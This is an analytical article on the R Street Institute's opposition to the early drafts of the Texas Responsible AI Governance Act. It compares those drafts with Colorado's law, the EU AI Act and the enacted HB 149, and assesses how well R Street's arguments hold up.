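# R Street Institute's campaign against the first version of the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act

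## The Texas bill, its models and the institute that opposed it

The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (TRAIGA) is a state law on artificial intelligence that took effect on 1 January 2026. Its sponsor, the Republican state representative Giovanni Capriglione, put forward three versions. In the autumn of 2024 he circulated an unnumbered draft for comment. On 23 December 2024 he filed a revised text as House Bill (HB) 1709, and on 14 March 2025 he filed a much narrower bill, HB 149, which became the law. The first two versions would have placed many duties on companies whose AI systems help decide who gets a loan, a home or medical treatment, but Capriglione dropped that scheme in HB 149.

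The R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington, D.C., opposed the bill from the draft onwards. Even if the rewrite matched R Street's criticisms, that would not show that R Street caused it.

Former employees of the Heartland Institute, another free-market group, founded the R Street Institute in 2012. Its mission, according to its *About R Street* page, is "to support free markets and limited, effective government". It takes no government funding, and some of its staff work in Texas.

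R Street's main voice on the Texas bill was Adam Thierer, a resident senior fellow on its technology and innovation team. According to the institute's profile, *Adam Thierer*, he previously worked at similar policy organizations: the Cato Institute, the Heritage Foundation and, for twelve years, George Mason University's Mercatus Center. He joined R Street in 2022. As the title of his book *Permissionless Innovation* suggests, he wants people to be free to build and sell new technology by default, and the law to intervene when someone does harm. He calls the opposite approach precautionary regulation, meaning rules that impose duties before anyone has shown a harm. His article on the autumn 2024 draft, *Texas Should Reject the European Path Toward AI Regulation*, treats the draft as an example of precautionary regulation.

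Capriglione was an unlikely target for a free-market group. He chaired the Texas legislature's Innovation and Technology Caucus, and Industry Insider's *State Legislator Reveals AI Regulation Bill Draft* traced parts of his 41-page draft to responses to the caucus's January 2024 request for information. The recommendations he adopted included confining regulation to high-risk systems.

### How a high-risk regime works

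A high-risk regime regulates AI by what people use it for, so the same program can carry many special duties for some uses and none for others. If a company sells software for scoring rental applicants to a large landlord, for example, these laws call the software company the developer because it builds the system, and the landlord the deployer because it uses the system.

Capriglione's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 1709) listed thirteen areas in which a decision could be "consequential", meaning that it materially affects a person's access to something, its cost or its terms. These included housing, insurance, financial services, health care, education, legal services and parole. The bill classed an AI system as high-risk if it was a "substantial factor" in such a decision, meaning that it outweighed every other factor. Software that scores rental applicants,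 for example, would be high-risk if a landlord relied mainly on the score. The autumn 2024 draft had set a lower threshold.

HB 1709 exempted calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers and other everyday tools unless someone used them to make a consequential decision. A spreadsheet that ranked tenants could therefore have been covered. The bill entirely exempted small businesses, as defined by the federal Small Business Administration. It counted employment decisions as consequential, but its definition of "consumer" excluded anyone acting in an employment context, so it is unclear how many of the duties would have applied to an employer screening applicants.

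The regime aims to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful discrimination against a protected group that arises from the use of an AI system. State and federal law already prohibited such discrimination in Texas. The regime adds duties to look for it in advance, and most of the dispute over the bill is about whether those duties are worth the burden.

A rental score can produce worse results for one ethnic group without anyone intending it, for instance by giving weight to an applicant's postcode. Lawyers call a worse outcome for a protected group, intended or not, a disparate impact. Capriglione's autumn 2024 draft of the *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* included "differential treatment or impact" in its definition of discrimination. Advance testing makes most sense under such a definition, because testing a system's outputs can reveal a skewed result but not a motive.

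The developer carries the first duties. It owes "reasonable care" to protect consumers from risks of discrimination that it knows of or could reasonably foresee. Before handing the system over it must also give the deployer a written "High-Risk Report", covering:

- how the deployer should and should not use the system;
- its known limitations, and its performance on measures such as accuracy and reliability;
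- the foreseeable risks of discrimination;
- the type of data that went into training it, and the checks the developer made for bias in that data.

If the developer knew that the score works poorly for applicants with short credit histories, the landlord in the example would learn this from the report before relying on the score.

The landlord also owes reasonable care and must complete an impact assessment, a written review of the system's purpose, its data, the risks of discrimination and the safeguards against them. HB 1709 called for an assessment every year and another within ninety days of any substantial modification, with records kept for three years after the system's last use. If applicants deal with the software directly, the landlord must tell each of them that it is an AI system, what factors it uses and how people and software share the work, even where the use of AI is obvious.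 An applicant could appeal a decision that harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, and could demand an explanation of the system's role in it. Developer and deployer must also each adopt a risk management policy before deployment, to be judged partly against guidance from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology.

The state attorney general enforces the bill and can demand a firm's risk policy and impact assessments. The attorney general must give a firm thirty days' notice before suing. The firm faces a fine unless it fixes the problem in that time and documents the fix, an arrangement known as a right to cure.

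The bill also presumed that a firm had used reasonable care if it had carried out its listed duties, and the attorney general would have had to prove otherwise. A cautious firm would probably have taken "reasonable care" to mean keeping its paperwork complete. That made the duty more predictable than the phrase suggests or its critics acknowledged, but it also made the paperwork hard to avoid.

Besides the high-risk regime, both early versions banned some uses of AI outright, including social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or personal traits). They also set up a state AI council and a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which firms could test AI systems for up to 36 months with some rules suspended.

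### Colorado and the European Union

Colorado had already enacted this structure on 17 May 2024 as Senate Bill 24-205, the first law of its kind in an American state. The official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), describes the same division between developers and deployers, as well as the same impact assessments, risk policies, notices to consumers and presumption of reasonable care for firms that comply. The Texas and Colorado measures also use the same words for the duty of care, which covers "any known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination". Both gave enforcement to the state's attorney general.

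The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is broader than Colorado's law. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights in general, while Colorado's duties deal with discrimination. The European Commission describes four levels of risk, from uses that the act bans to those it does not regulate. High-risk uses, the level just below the bans, include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates creditworthiness, safety components in transport and surgical robots, and systems for policing and border control. Providers must meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity before they put such a system on the market.

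The bill's text partly supports R Street's charge that Texas was following Europe, though more in the list of bans than in the high-risk duties. Colorado's summary mentions no banned uses. The European Commission's list of bans includes manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring, scraping of images for facial recognition, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the use of biometric data to deduce protected traits. The autumn 2024 Texas draft had a counterpart to each. It went further than the European act on emotion recognition, banning it everywhere unless the person had expressly consented.

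Sources differ on how much that resemblance matters. Meyer (2025), in *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill*, reported that the Texas and Colorado measures arguably drew heavily on the European approach. He quoted Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, who called the Texas bill "not nearly as broad or as burdensome" as the European law. Thierer (2025), in *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, described Colorado's law and its imitators as "modeled after European tech regulations". These descriptions can both be true, because Scherer was comparing the scope of the measures and Thierer was comparing their method.

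Neither model's high-risk duties have taken effect yet, so both sides in Texas were forecasting when they argued about what a high-risk regime does to an economy. Colorado repealed its act on 14 May 2026, weeks before it was due to start, and Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) points out that the 2024 version will therefore never take effect. The replacement, summarised in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), keeps notices to consumers and a right to human review, with duties from 1 January 2027. The EU's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Council of the EU, in *Artificial Intelligence*, announced their postponement to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for systems inside other products.

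### The working group and its convenor

Capriglione had a personal link to Colorado's lawmakers, which his critics emphasized. He sat on the steering committee of the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, a bipartisan forum of more than 200 state lawmakers from over 45 states. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a think tank that gets over 90 percent of its funding from the private sector, convened the group and announced its expansion on 21 October 2024. The committee had eleven members, three of them Republicans. James Maroney, a Connecticut senator whose state had nearly passed a similar law, chaired it. Robert Rodriguez of Colorado, later a prime sponsor of that state's 2026 replacement act, also served on it.

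Thierer mentioned Capriglione's seat and his bill's likeness to the Colorado law in a single sentence, and left readers to connect them. The Forum rejected any such connection. In its questions and answers page, *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*, the Future of Privacy Forum calls itself a "neutral facilitator" and says that lawmakers choose the topics and agenda. It also denies that the working group, as a group, aimed to advance particular policies, but allows that individual members might publish model bills. In an open letter, IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, lawmakers from the group announced that they were working together on legislation for 2025 and would release draft models by early January, none of which would carry the whole group's endorsement.

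On 25 February 2025 the Forum's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, answered the critics. He wrote that the Forum had played no role in the Texas bill and had taken no position on it. Capriglione had instead worked on it with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative group. Polonetsky also announced that the Forum would stop supporting the working group.

He was defending his organisation against attack, so his denial deserves some caution. In a review of state bills from 2023 and 2024, the Future of Privacy Forum had described itself as having "directly engaged with state policymakers on numerous proposals", which is a more active role than hosting meetings. But that remark is general and isn't evidence that the forum helped write the Texas bill. The shared wording makes it very likely that Capriglione or someone helping him worked from Colorado's act or a closely related text. Because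 the act was public, they could have copied it without sitting on a committee.

### From draft to law

Industry Insider reported that Capriglione emailed the draft to stakeholders "on Monday". A copy was online by 1 November 2024, so that Monday was 28 October at the latest. BillTrack50's *TX HB1709* (2024) covers the later steps of the abandoned bill, and Plural Policy's *HB 149* (2025) covers those of the successful one.

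| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| By 28 October 2024 | Capriglione circulates the autumn 2024 draft |
| 18 November 2024 | His deadline for comments on the draft |
| 23 December 2024 | He files HB 1709 |
| 14 March 2025 | He files HB 149 |
| 23 April 2025 | The House passes HB 149 by 146 votes to 3 |
| 23 May 2025 | The Senate passes it with changes |
| 30 May 2025 | The House agrees to the Senate's changes |
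| 22 June 2025 | Governor Greg Abbott signs it |
| 1 January 2026 | HB 149 takes effect |

R Street's article and the coalition letter, its other main attack on the bill, both predate the filing of HB 1709 and are about the autumn 2024 draft. In the article, R Street objects to the phrase "contributing factor" and to fines of up to $100,000. Capriglione had changed both by the time he filed the bill on 23 December, so some of R Street's criticisms don't apply to the text of HB 1709.

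HB 149 is the later bill despite its lower number, and it was a new bill rather than an amendment of HB 1709. On 14 March 2025 the House referred both to the same committee, Delivery of Government Efficiency, where HB 1709 stayed until it died on 2 June. Fellow Republicans had found the Colorado language too restrictive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Gov. Abbott Signs AI Measure to Prevent Potential Abuse* (2025). R Street opposed the replacement too and urged Abbott to veto it.

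In his signing message, Abbott noted that a pending federal budget bill would forbid states to enforce AI laws for ten years, and said he was signing because it was unclear what federal law would end up providing. On 3 April 2025, Thierer had urged a US House working group to consider a moratorium on new state AI rules, including laws like Colorado's. Such a moratorium would be close to preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law.

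## What R Street published and how its arguments hold up

R Street published two texts against the autumn 2024 draft. The first was an article by Thierer, which came out within days of the draft's release. Thierer (2022), a running list of his work that he last updated in April 2025, dates the article to 31 October 2024. The second was a letter to Texas legislators from Thierer and 23 co-signatories, including Grover Norquist of Americans for Tax Reform. R Street Institute's *Letters* page dates the letter to 9 December 2024. According to his list, Thierer addressed the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group on the same day. Capriglione sat on the group's steering committee, but it is unknown whether he attended.

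The wording of both texts suggests that they address the draft. In his R Street article, Thierer calls the measure a "draft" and quotes its phrase "contributing factor", which Capriglione later changed. The letter's signatories opposed "draft legislation", and Texas Policy Research (2024) posted a copy of the letter that links to the draft.

R Street seems to have published nothing devoted to HB 1709. For the period between the bill's filing in December and its replacement in March, Thierer's list includes testimony against similar bills in Virginia, Nebraska and Connecticut, but no title about Texas. R Street's letters page, which runs to 19 February 2025, has a letter to Texas senators about bail but none about HB 1709. Thierer may have discussed the bill in passing, for instance in his January compendium of bills linked to the working group. Other critics did review the new text, including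 the Foundation for American Innovation, whose *Texas Plows Ahead* described HB 1709 as better than the draft in some important ways and worse in others.

### Existing law and duties before harm

Thierer's main legal argument is that discrimination "is already flatly illegal under Texas and federal statutes", so anyone harmed by a biased system can already seek a remedy. The draft supports the first of these claims, because Capriglione defined algorithmic discrimination to cover only what was already unlawful. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, made a similar objection to HB 1709 in Fortune (2025), calling the bill "a third layer of regulation".

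The Transparency Coalition, a group that supported the bill, disputed this in its *FAQ for Texas TRAIGA skeptics* (17 February 2025), arguing that current law focuses on intentional discrimination, while an automated tool can do serious damage without anyone intending it. This overstates the gap in current law, because the US Supreme Court held in a 2015 case from Texas that the federal Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, and federal employment law covers it too. The bill would not have closed the remaining gap, because Capriglione again limited the definition in HB 1709 to discrimination that existing law forbids.

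A better defence of the bill is that discrimination by software is hard to notice. A tenant rejected because of a score may never learn that there was a score, let alone how other applicants scored, so a right to sue is of little use. The notices and impact assessments in the draft would have provided some of the missing information, and Thierer doesn't say how else people would get it.

Thierer's second objection is to the timing of the duties. He wrote that rules like these treat new systems as "guilty until proven innocent" and make innovators seek "the equivalent of permission slips" or face new penalties. He was right that the duties came before any harm, since the draft required a risk management policy and a High-Risk Report in advance. But "permission slips" exaggerates them, because the draft didn't require a permit or official approval to launch a system.

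He also made some mistakes about the details:

- He wrote that deployers would have to carry out impact assessments before launch. The draft instead required them twice a year and within ninety days of a substantial modification. The twice-yearly schedule, which he did not mention, was arguably the heavier burden.
- He listed opt-out rules for targeted advertising among the new requirements. Texas privacy law already contained that opt-out, and the draft reprinted it while adding one for the sale or sharing of personal data for use in AI systems.
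- He gave the maximum fine as $100,000 per violation. That applied to banned uses and to violations that a firm could not cure. A firm that failed to fix an ordinary breach of the high-risk duties faced $5,000 to $10,000, although continued non-compliance could add up to $20,000 a day.

These mistakes don't undo his general point that the law should judge what a system does, not "hypothetical worst-case scenarios" about its design. The draft's bans illustrate the problem better than the paperwork he concentrated on. They covered any system "capable of" inferring a person's emotions without express consent, or capable of producing certain unlawful sexual images. Read literally, the second ban would have applied to a general-purpose image generator that nobody had misused.

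Supporters argued for acting early because the harm had already begun. The Transparency Coalition wrote that algorithmic discrimination was affecting Texans "right now", and quoted examples from *MIT Technology Review* of people who lose out on loans, jobs, homes or organ transplants because of software. The examples are plausible, but the coalition did not document a case in Texas. Thierer accused the bills' drafters of presuming that such discrimination is "ubiquitous". A legislature can reasonably require testing for a much rarer problem if the stakes are high enough, so he would have needed to show that the testing costs more than the harm it prevents.

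### Vague terms, the council and open source

Thierer objected that "contributing factor" and "consequential decision" are open to considerable interpretation. The draft did define a contributing factor, as one intended to be considered alone or with other criteria, or to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. The definition's main fault was that it was too broad, since it would have covered almost any AI output that a loan officer was supposed to look at, however little weight the output carried.

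The concept of a "consequential decision" was less novel than Thierer suggested. The draft's test was a "material legal, or similarly significant, effect", and Texas privacy law already used nearly the same phrase in its rules on profiling, so companies had some experience with it. But the draft's list of fifteen areas included food, water, elections and "surveillance or monitoring systems", and it is hard to tell what some of these cover. For example, a supermarket that used AI to set prices might have been making consequential decisions about food.

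The draft also had a flaw that would have helped Thierer's case. In describing the High-Risk Report, Capriglione used the undefined term "substantial factor" instead of "contributing factor", the term used in the rest of the draft.

The criticism of the proposed Artificial Intelligence Council holds up well. The council was meant partly to ensure that AI development in Texas is "safe, ethical, and in the public interest", and Thierer pointed out that the draft defined none of these terms. He could have gone further, since the draft also let the council adopt rules on "standards for ethical artificial intelligence development and deployment". Other provisions limited the council somewhat. Its advisory opinions were for state agencies that asked for them, its rules had to align with existing state law, and the governor, lieutenant governor and speaker of the House would have appointed its eight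 members. It is unclear whether a private company could have broken the law by ignoring the council's ethical standards, and companies' lawyers would have had to consider that risk.

The draft exempted developers of open-source systems, which they publish for others to use and modify, on certain conditions. One condition was that the developer had taken "reasonable steps" to ensure that nobody could use the system as a high-risk system without substantial modifications. Thierer objected that developers cannot give "ironclad guarantees" about how others will modify a system after its release. This misreads the condition, which required only reasonable steps and covered only uses without substantial modifications.

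His conclusion is still sound. Someone can use a general-purpose language model to rank job or rental applicants by typing instructions, without modifying the model, and it is hard to see what reasonable steps would prevent that when anyone can download it. The exemption also required that the system "is not deployed as" a high-risk system. On a literal reading, a developer could have lost the exemption because of what a stranger did with the model. The coalition letter mentions the draft's "limited open-source protections" but doesn't explain the limits.

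### Compliance costs and who would bear them

The argument about small businesses is the weakest in the two texts. In the letter in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Texas Lawmakers Against Heavy-Handed Regulation Of AI*, the signatories argued that the regulatory burden "particularly hurts small businesses that lack the resources of larger corporations" and so favours "Big Tech". But the draft exempted small businesses, as HB 1709 later did. The federal definition of a small business is also generous. Its limits vary by industry, and in 2024 a software publisher with $40 million in annual revenue still counted as small. Neither the signatories nor Thierer, who warned in his article of burdens on "small and mid-sized firms", mentioned the exemption.

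The argument is stronger for mid-sized firms. A landlord just above the federal limit would have needed two impact assessments a year for its scoring software, the same as a national chain, but would have had fewer tenants over whom to spread the cost. A growing firm would have taken on all the duties as soon as it crossed the limit. The draft eased these burdens slightly by letting one assessment cover several comparable systems and by making a firm's size a factor in judging its risk policy.

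The Texas bill might have affected small firms indirectly. A large landlord would have needed information about a system's data and limitations to complete an assessment, and would probably have required it by contract even from an exempt software supplier. These costs would have been much smaller than the ones in the letter, and R Street did not estimate them. In March 2025, R Street cited an estimate of nearly $30 million in compliance costs for AI developers under Virginia's bill, but it came from the Chamber of Progress, an industry association that opposed that bill.

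The Transparency Coalition argued that the Texas bill would help smaller companies. It said large developers were shifting liability for AI errors onto the businesses that deploy their systems, and that the bill would have divided it more fairly. That is doubtful, because although deployers would have received better information from developers, they would also have had to write regular assessments, assign trained staff to oversee decisions, notify consumers and report suspected discrimination within ten days.

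Thierer and the coalition also predicted that the bill would make Texas less attractive to technology companies. He wrote that some innovators might relocate, and the letter's signatories thought the bill "more likely to drive tech investment away" than to make Texas a centre for AI. As evidence, Thierer pointed to companies that had left California for Texas to escape high taxes and regulation. But a company could not have escaped this bill by moving, because it covered anyone who did business in Texas or made a product or service that Texans used. An AI company in Austin that moved to Oklahoma and kept its Texan customers would have had the same duties as before. A more plausible prediction was that some companies would withhold products from Texas, which would have hurt Texan customers wherever the companies were based.

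### The Utah alternative

R Street wanted Texas to copy Utah instead. Thierer recommended Utah's S.B. 149 and a Model State AI Act based on it and written by the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model bills for conservative state lawmakers. Under the ALEC model, a state inventories how people use AI, then looks for rules that hold AI back and for "regulatory gaps" where existing law does not prevent a harm. A "Learning Laboratory" lets companies test products under agreements with state officials that relax some rules and set terms for limiting the risks. Texas Policy Research's *Texas Lawmakers Face Decision on Comprehensive AI Regulation* likewise described Utah as relying on existing laws and voluntary good practice, and conceded that this "may leave some regulatory gaps".

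Texas could have followed this advice without starting again. Thierer praised two parts of the draft, the regulatory sandbox and a programme of grants for training workers in AI, as "more sensible policy steps" to build on. The sandbox serves much the same purpose as Utah's laboratory. The draft also required state agencies to include AI systems in their technology inventories, which resembles part of the ALEC model, although Thierer didn't mention it.

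Norquist praised Utah on more political grounds, saying in a statement from Americans for Tax Reform that it often governs more consistently with its conservative reputation than Texas does. Republican legislators in Austin may have found that comparison more uncomfortable than the one with Brussels.

### Was it a European law?

In both texts, R Street and its allies relied on guilt by association. Thierer linked the Texas bill to Europe, and the letter's signatories linked it to Colorado and California. The most detailed test of the European comparison concerns Virginia's HB 2094, a bill on high-risk AI that Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed on 24 March 2025. R Street had said HB 2094 was built on the EU's "failed regulatory model". Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, named R Street and set out to check the claim in *After the Virginia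 AI Bill Was Vetoed, What's Next for State-Level AI*.

Caroli found that the Virginia bill shared several concepts with the EU's AI Act, including the risk-based approach, the conditions for not counting a system as high-risk and the labelling of AI-generated content. The duties differed far more. The European act treats an AI system as a product that must meet technical standards. By her count, it sets nine requirements for each high-risk system and ten more obligations for the company providing it, whereas the Virginia bill gave developers two obligations in all. She concluded that it was "simply factually incorrect" to sound the alarm about such state bills as if they matched the European act.

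A comparison with the autumn 2024 draft shows that only some of Caroli's findings about Virginia's bill apply to Texas, although R Street called the original Texas bill "very similar" to Virginia's.

| | Virginia HB 2094 | Autumn 2024 Texas draft | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banned uses | None | Seven | Yes |
| Duties for distributors | None | Yes | Yes |
| Technical standards for each high-risk system | None | None | Yes |
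| Maximum fine for breaching a high-risk duty | $10,000 | $10,000, or $100,000 if incurable, plus up to $20,000 a day | €15 million |
| Main enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | National market authorities |

The Texas draft was closer to the European act than Virginia's bill was. Some of its high-risk provisions follow the European text almost word for word, including the duty to withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules and the clause that makes a company a developer if it puts its own trademark on someone else's system. Lawyers noticed the resemblance at the time. Inside Privacy's *Texas Legislature to Consider Sweeping AI Legislation in 2025* described the draft as modelled on both the Colorado and EU acts. Orrick's *The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) traced HB 1709's approach to the EU and described its definition of "high-risk" as even broader.

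Thierer therefore had a better case against Texas than against Virginia, though he quoted little of the text that supports it. The part of Caroli's analysis that still applies is the difference in regulatory burden. Texas would not have set technical standards for each system or created a network of inspectors, and its fines would have been far lower, although a company fined at the top daily rate for a full year would have owed $7.3 million.

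Thierer's claim about the effects of European regulation is much weaker. He wrote that mandates of this kind had "decimated" Europe's technology industry, and noted that six of the world's seven trillion-dollar companies were American and that Europe had no major AI company in the top 25. The AI Act had been in force for less than three months, so it can't explain a gap that had been growing for decades. Older European rules, such as those on privacy, may have contributed, but so may many other things. Thierer's only support for blaming regulation is that people often blame it. The EU later postponed its high-risk rules, which suggests that they were hard to prepare for but doesn't show their economic effect.

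### Colorado as a warning

The Colorado comparison has held up better. When Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's act in May 2024, he expressed concern about its effect on an industry "fueling critical technological advancements" and asked Congress for a single federal approach. The article and the letter both reported this accurately. It was fair to tell Texas that the first governor to approve such a law had doubts about it even as he signed it.

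Colorado's legislators came to share them, and replaced the act with a narrower one before the original took effect. Thierer later cited the state as an example in *Colorado's AI Law Is a Cautionary Tale for the Nation*, a *Reason* magazine article. The repeal supports his view that the model was politically and practically difficult. It doesn't confirm his economic forecast, because no company ever had to comply with the original act. Not everyone in Colorado thought the act went too far. Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Coalition of Advocates Calling for Pro-Consumer Updates to the Colorado* (2024) reported that thirteen labour, consumer and civil rights groups urged legislators in December 2024 to keep the act's main protections and strengthen its enforcement.

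R Street's forecasts for Texas are untested for the same reason. The article and the letter are also selective, as one would expect from a group that campaigns for free markets, and leave out the small-business exemption, the right to cure and the presumption of reasonable care. The Transparency Coalition was no more balanced when it told sceptics that AI "currently has no governance, no rules". The two R Street texts reliably record what the group objected to by December 2024, so readers can compare those objections with the law that Texas passed. However, they are poor evidence of what the draft would have cost and can't show whether they persuaded Capriglione.

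## What the rewrite removed, kept and added

Capriglione removed the entire high-risk regime in HB 149, which was the change R Street most wanted. Other parts of the rewrite went against R Street's requests. The table compares the four texts of the bill with R Street's late-2024 objections and with two parts of the draft that Thierer wanted to keep.

| R Street's objection or request | Autumn 2024 draft | HB 1709 | HB 149 as filed | HB 149 as enacted | Result |
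| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No paperwork before any harm | Risk policy, developer report, assessments twice a year | Same, with yearly assessments | None | None, apart from notices to patients | Met |
| Rely on existing discrimination law | Duty of care | Duty of care | Ban on intentional unlawful discrimination | Same ban, with exceptions for insurers and banks | Partly met |
| No vague triggers | "Contributing factor" | "Substantial factor" | Neither | Neither | Met |
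| No AI Council with undefined aims | Council can set ethical standards | Council can set ethical standards | No binding powers, aims still undefined | No binding powers, aims still undefined | Partly met |
| Protect open-source developers | Conditional exemption | Narrower exemption | No exemption, but no high-risk duties | No liability for other people's misuse | Met |
| Spare small and mid-sized firms | Small firms exempt | Small firms exempt | All firms covered, few duties | All firms covered, few duties | Partly met |
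| Lower maximum fine | $100,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | Not met |
| No European or Colorado model | High-risk regime and seven bans | High-risk regime and six bans | Bans only | Bans only | Partly met |
| Keep the sandbox | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Met |
| Keep the workforce grants | Yes | Yes | No | No | Not met |

Counting the rows would exaggerate the match, because several of the results follow from one decision. When Capriglione deleted the high-risk category, he also removed the paperwork and the disputed terms. The comparison also can't show that R Street caused the change. Other critics made many of the same objections, and Capriglione could have written the same text in response to any of them.

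### HB 1709 had already moved both ways

The bill Capriglione filed in December 2024 was milder than his draft in several ways. He replaced "contributing factor" with the narrower "substantial factor", which had to outweigh every other factor and be likely to alter the outcome. Impact assessments became yearly, and a company could reuse a similar assessment it had written to comply with another law. He also removed the ban on emotion recognition and the requirement that trained staff oversee consequential decisions.

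The same revision removed consumers' right to sue over banned uses of AI, which Capriglione had included in the draft. Consumers could have asked a court to order a company to stop and could have recovered their legal costs, but they could not have won damages.

The fines went the other way. For an ordinary violation that a company failed to fix in time, they rose tenfold.

| Version | Time to fix a violation | Ordinary violation left unfixed | Uncurable violation | Continuing violation, per day |
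| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autumn 2024 draft | 30 days | $5,000–10,000 | $40,000–100,000 | $1,000–20,000 |
| HB 1709 | 30 days | $50,000–100,000 | $80,000–200,000 | $2,000–40,000 |
| HB 149, as filed and as enacted | 60 days | $10,000–12,000 | $80,000–200,000 | $2,000–40,000 |

HB 1709 was also stricter than the draft in ways that drew less attention. The attorney general could demand a company's impact assessments, where the draft had mentioned only its risk policy. State agencies could suspend the licences of people who broke the bans. The open-source exemption became narrower because a developer now had to describe its training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build an equivalent system. Many developers who publish their models' weights (the numbers learned in training) do not describe their data in that much detail, so on this point Capriglione had moved further from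 R Street's position.

### From duties to bans

In HB 149, Capriglione replaced the duties with a list of banned uses, most of which depend on intent. A company may not develop or deploy an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected group, and disparate impact alone is not enough to show that intent. The ban on illegal sexual images also narrowed, from any system "capable of producing" them to only those that someone builds or distributes solely to produce them.

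The enacted law, which Capriglione also authored, keeps the intent standard. It exempts insurers from the discrimination ban if existing insurance rules on unfair practices apply to them, and treats federally insured banks as compliant if they obey banking law. Those exceptions are partly consistent with R Street's argument that existing law was sufficient. For everyone else, the law adds a state penalty for discrimination that was already illegal.

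The AI Council can no longer adopt rules or issue binding guidance. Its first purpose is still to ensure that AI systems are "ethical and developed in the public's best interest", and the law doesn't define those words any better than the draft did. This matters much less now that the council can only study, train and recommend. One of its tasks is to find laws that impede AI innovation and suggest reforms, which is close to the model act Thierer had recommended.

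He would have had less reason to like what happened to the two programmes he praised. Capriglione filed HB 149 without the workforce grants, and the legislature did not restore them. The sandbox survived. The state cannot punish participants for breaking rules it has waived for them, but it cannot waive TRAIGA's own bans. Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, therefore call the sandbox a "shallow safe harbor".

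The rewrite removed the exemption for small businesses, which R Street had campaigned for, but it also requires much less of them. A small software company now has to avoid a few intentional harms and may have to answer questions from the attorney general. It does not have to write reports or assessments.

Some European and Colorado language also survived. The ban on social scoring in HB 149 as filed follows the EU's AI Act almost word for word, although it applies only to government bodies. Texas dropped the Colorado regime, but the enacted law uses the definition of an AI system from Colorado's 2024 act. That definition replaced a narrower one based on machine learning.

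### A tenant-screening company under each version

The first two versions of the bill defined "deploy" to include "commercialize". A company that built software for scoring rental applicants and sold it to landlords would therefore probably have counted as both developer and deployer, if it was too large for the small-business exemption.

Under the draft, a company that supplied landlords with decision-making software would have had to adopt a risk policy, give each landlord a High-Risk Report, assess the software twice a year and assign trained people to oversee its decisions. If the company skipped an assessment and ignored the attorney general's notice, it would have faced a fine of up to $10,000, plus up to $20,000 for each day it continued. A violation that could not be corrected would have carried a fine of up to $100,000.

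HB 1709 would have required one assessment a year and no assigned overseers, but skipping the assessment could have brought a fine of up to $100,000, plus up to $40,000 a day. An uncurable violation could have brought a $200,000 fine. The company would have had these duties only if its score outweighed every other factor. The same software would have been high-risk for a landlord who relied mainly on the score but not for one who cared more about income, and the company might not have known how each landlord used the score.

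HB 149 as filed no longer required the company to do an assessment, so it could not have been fined for skipping one. It would have broken the law by discriminating on purpose, for example by marking down applicants with foreign names to keep immigrants out. The maximum fine was $12,000 if the company could have fixed the violation and $200,000 if it could not, again with up to $40,000 for each day the violation continued. If the scores were skewed against an ethnic group by accident, the company would not have violated HB 149, though it might still have violated federal housing law.

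Rejected applicants still had some protection at that stage. They could appeal an AI system's decision if it harmed their "health, welfare, safety, or fundamental rights", and could demand an explanation. This right was broader than its equivalent in HB 1709 because it covered every AI system and added the word "welfare". The legislature removed it before passing the bill.

Under the enacted law, the company faces the same fines as in the filed version but has no routine duties to applicants. Only government agencies and health-care providers have to disclose that they use AI. The rewrite therefore removed the draft's notices to applicants and added no other way to tell them about the score.

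### R Street's two verdicts

The R Street Institute's first assessment of HB 149, in March 2025, was favourable. It said the bill "sheds the most heavy-handed elements of the earlier measure" and "now largely avoids" the Colorado model. That fairly describes the changes to the high-risk regime, but the analysis didn't mention the higher maximum fine, the loss of the small-business exemption or a new ban on political viewpoint discrimination.

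The most aggressive addition in HB 149 as filed barred anyone from developing or deploying AI in a way that "intentionally results in political viewpoint discrimination". Under it, online services could not use AI to remove, demonetise or restrict users because of their political speech, even if a person supervised the decision. It made exceptions for threats, obscenity and other unlawful material.

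NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, told the House committee that this repeated the approach of HB 20, a 2021 Texas law against viewpoint-based moderation on large social media platforms. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court sent the dispute over that law back to a lower court, but reasoned that a platform's choices about which posts to show are protected speech. Americans for Prosperity (2025), a free-market advocacy group, cited the same case and warned that the clause would invite a legal challenge. It also objected that the bill treated political viewpoint as a protected class.

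NetChoice had a second complaint, that the bill's unclear idea of "intent" could make developers liable for illegal outputs that users had prompted.

Legislators dealt with most of this. A House amendment replaced the viewpoint ban with a ban on AI whose "sole intent" is to impair someone's rights under the US Constitution. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (20 May 2025) includes this narrower clause. The final text adds that the clause does not create or expand any constitutional right. The First Amendment restrains governments rather than private companies, so the clause probably leaves a social network free to moderate as it likes. The final text also protects a company from liability when someone else uses its system for a banned purpose.

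After the legislature approved the bill, Thierer said that it had improved but "still represents excessive regulation of AI commerce and speech", according to R Street Institute's *Texas lawmakers approve sweeping AI bill*. He thought Congress should handle these issues, and predicted a court challenge if the bill became law.

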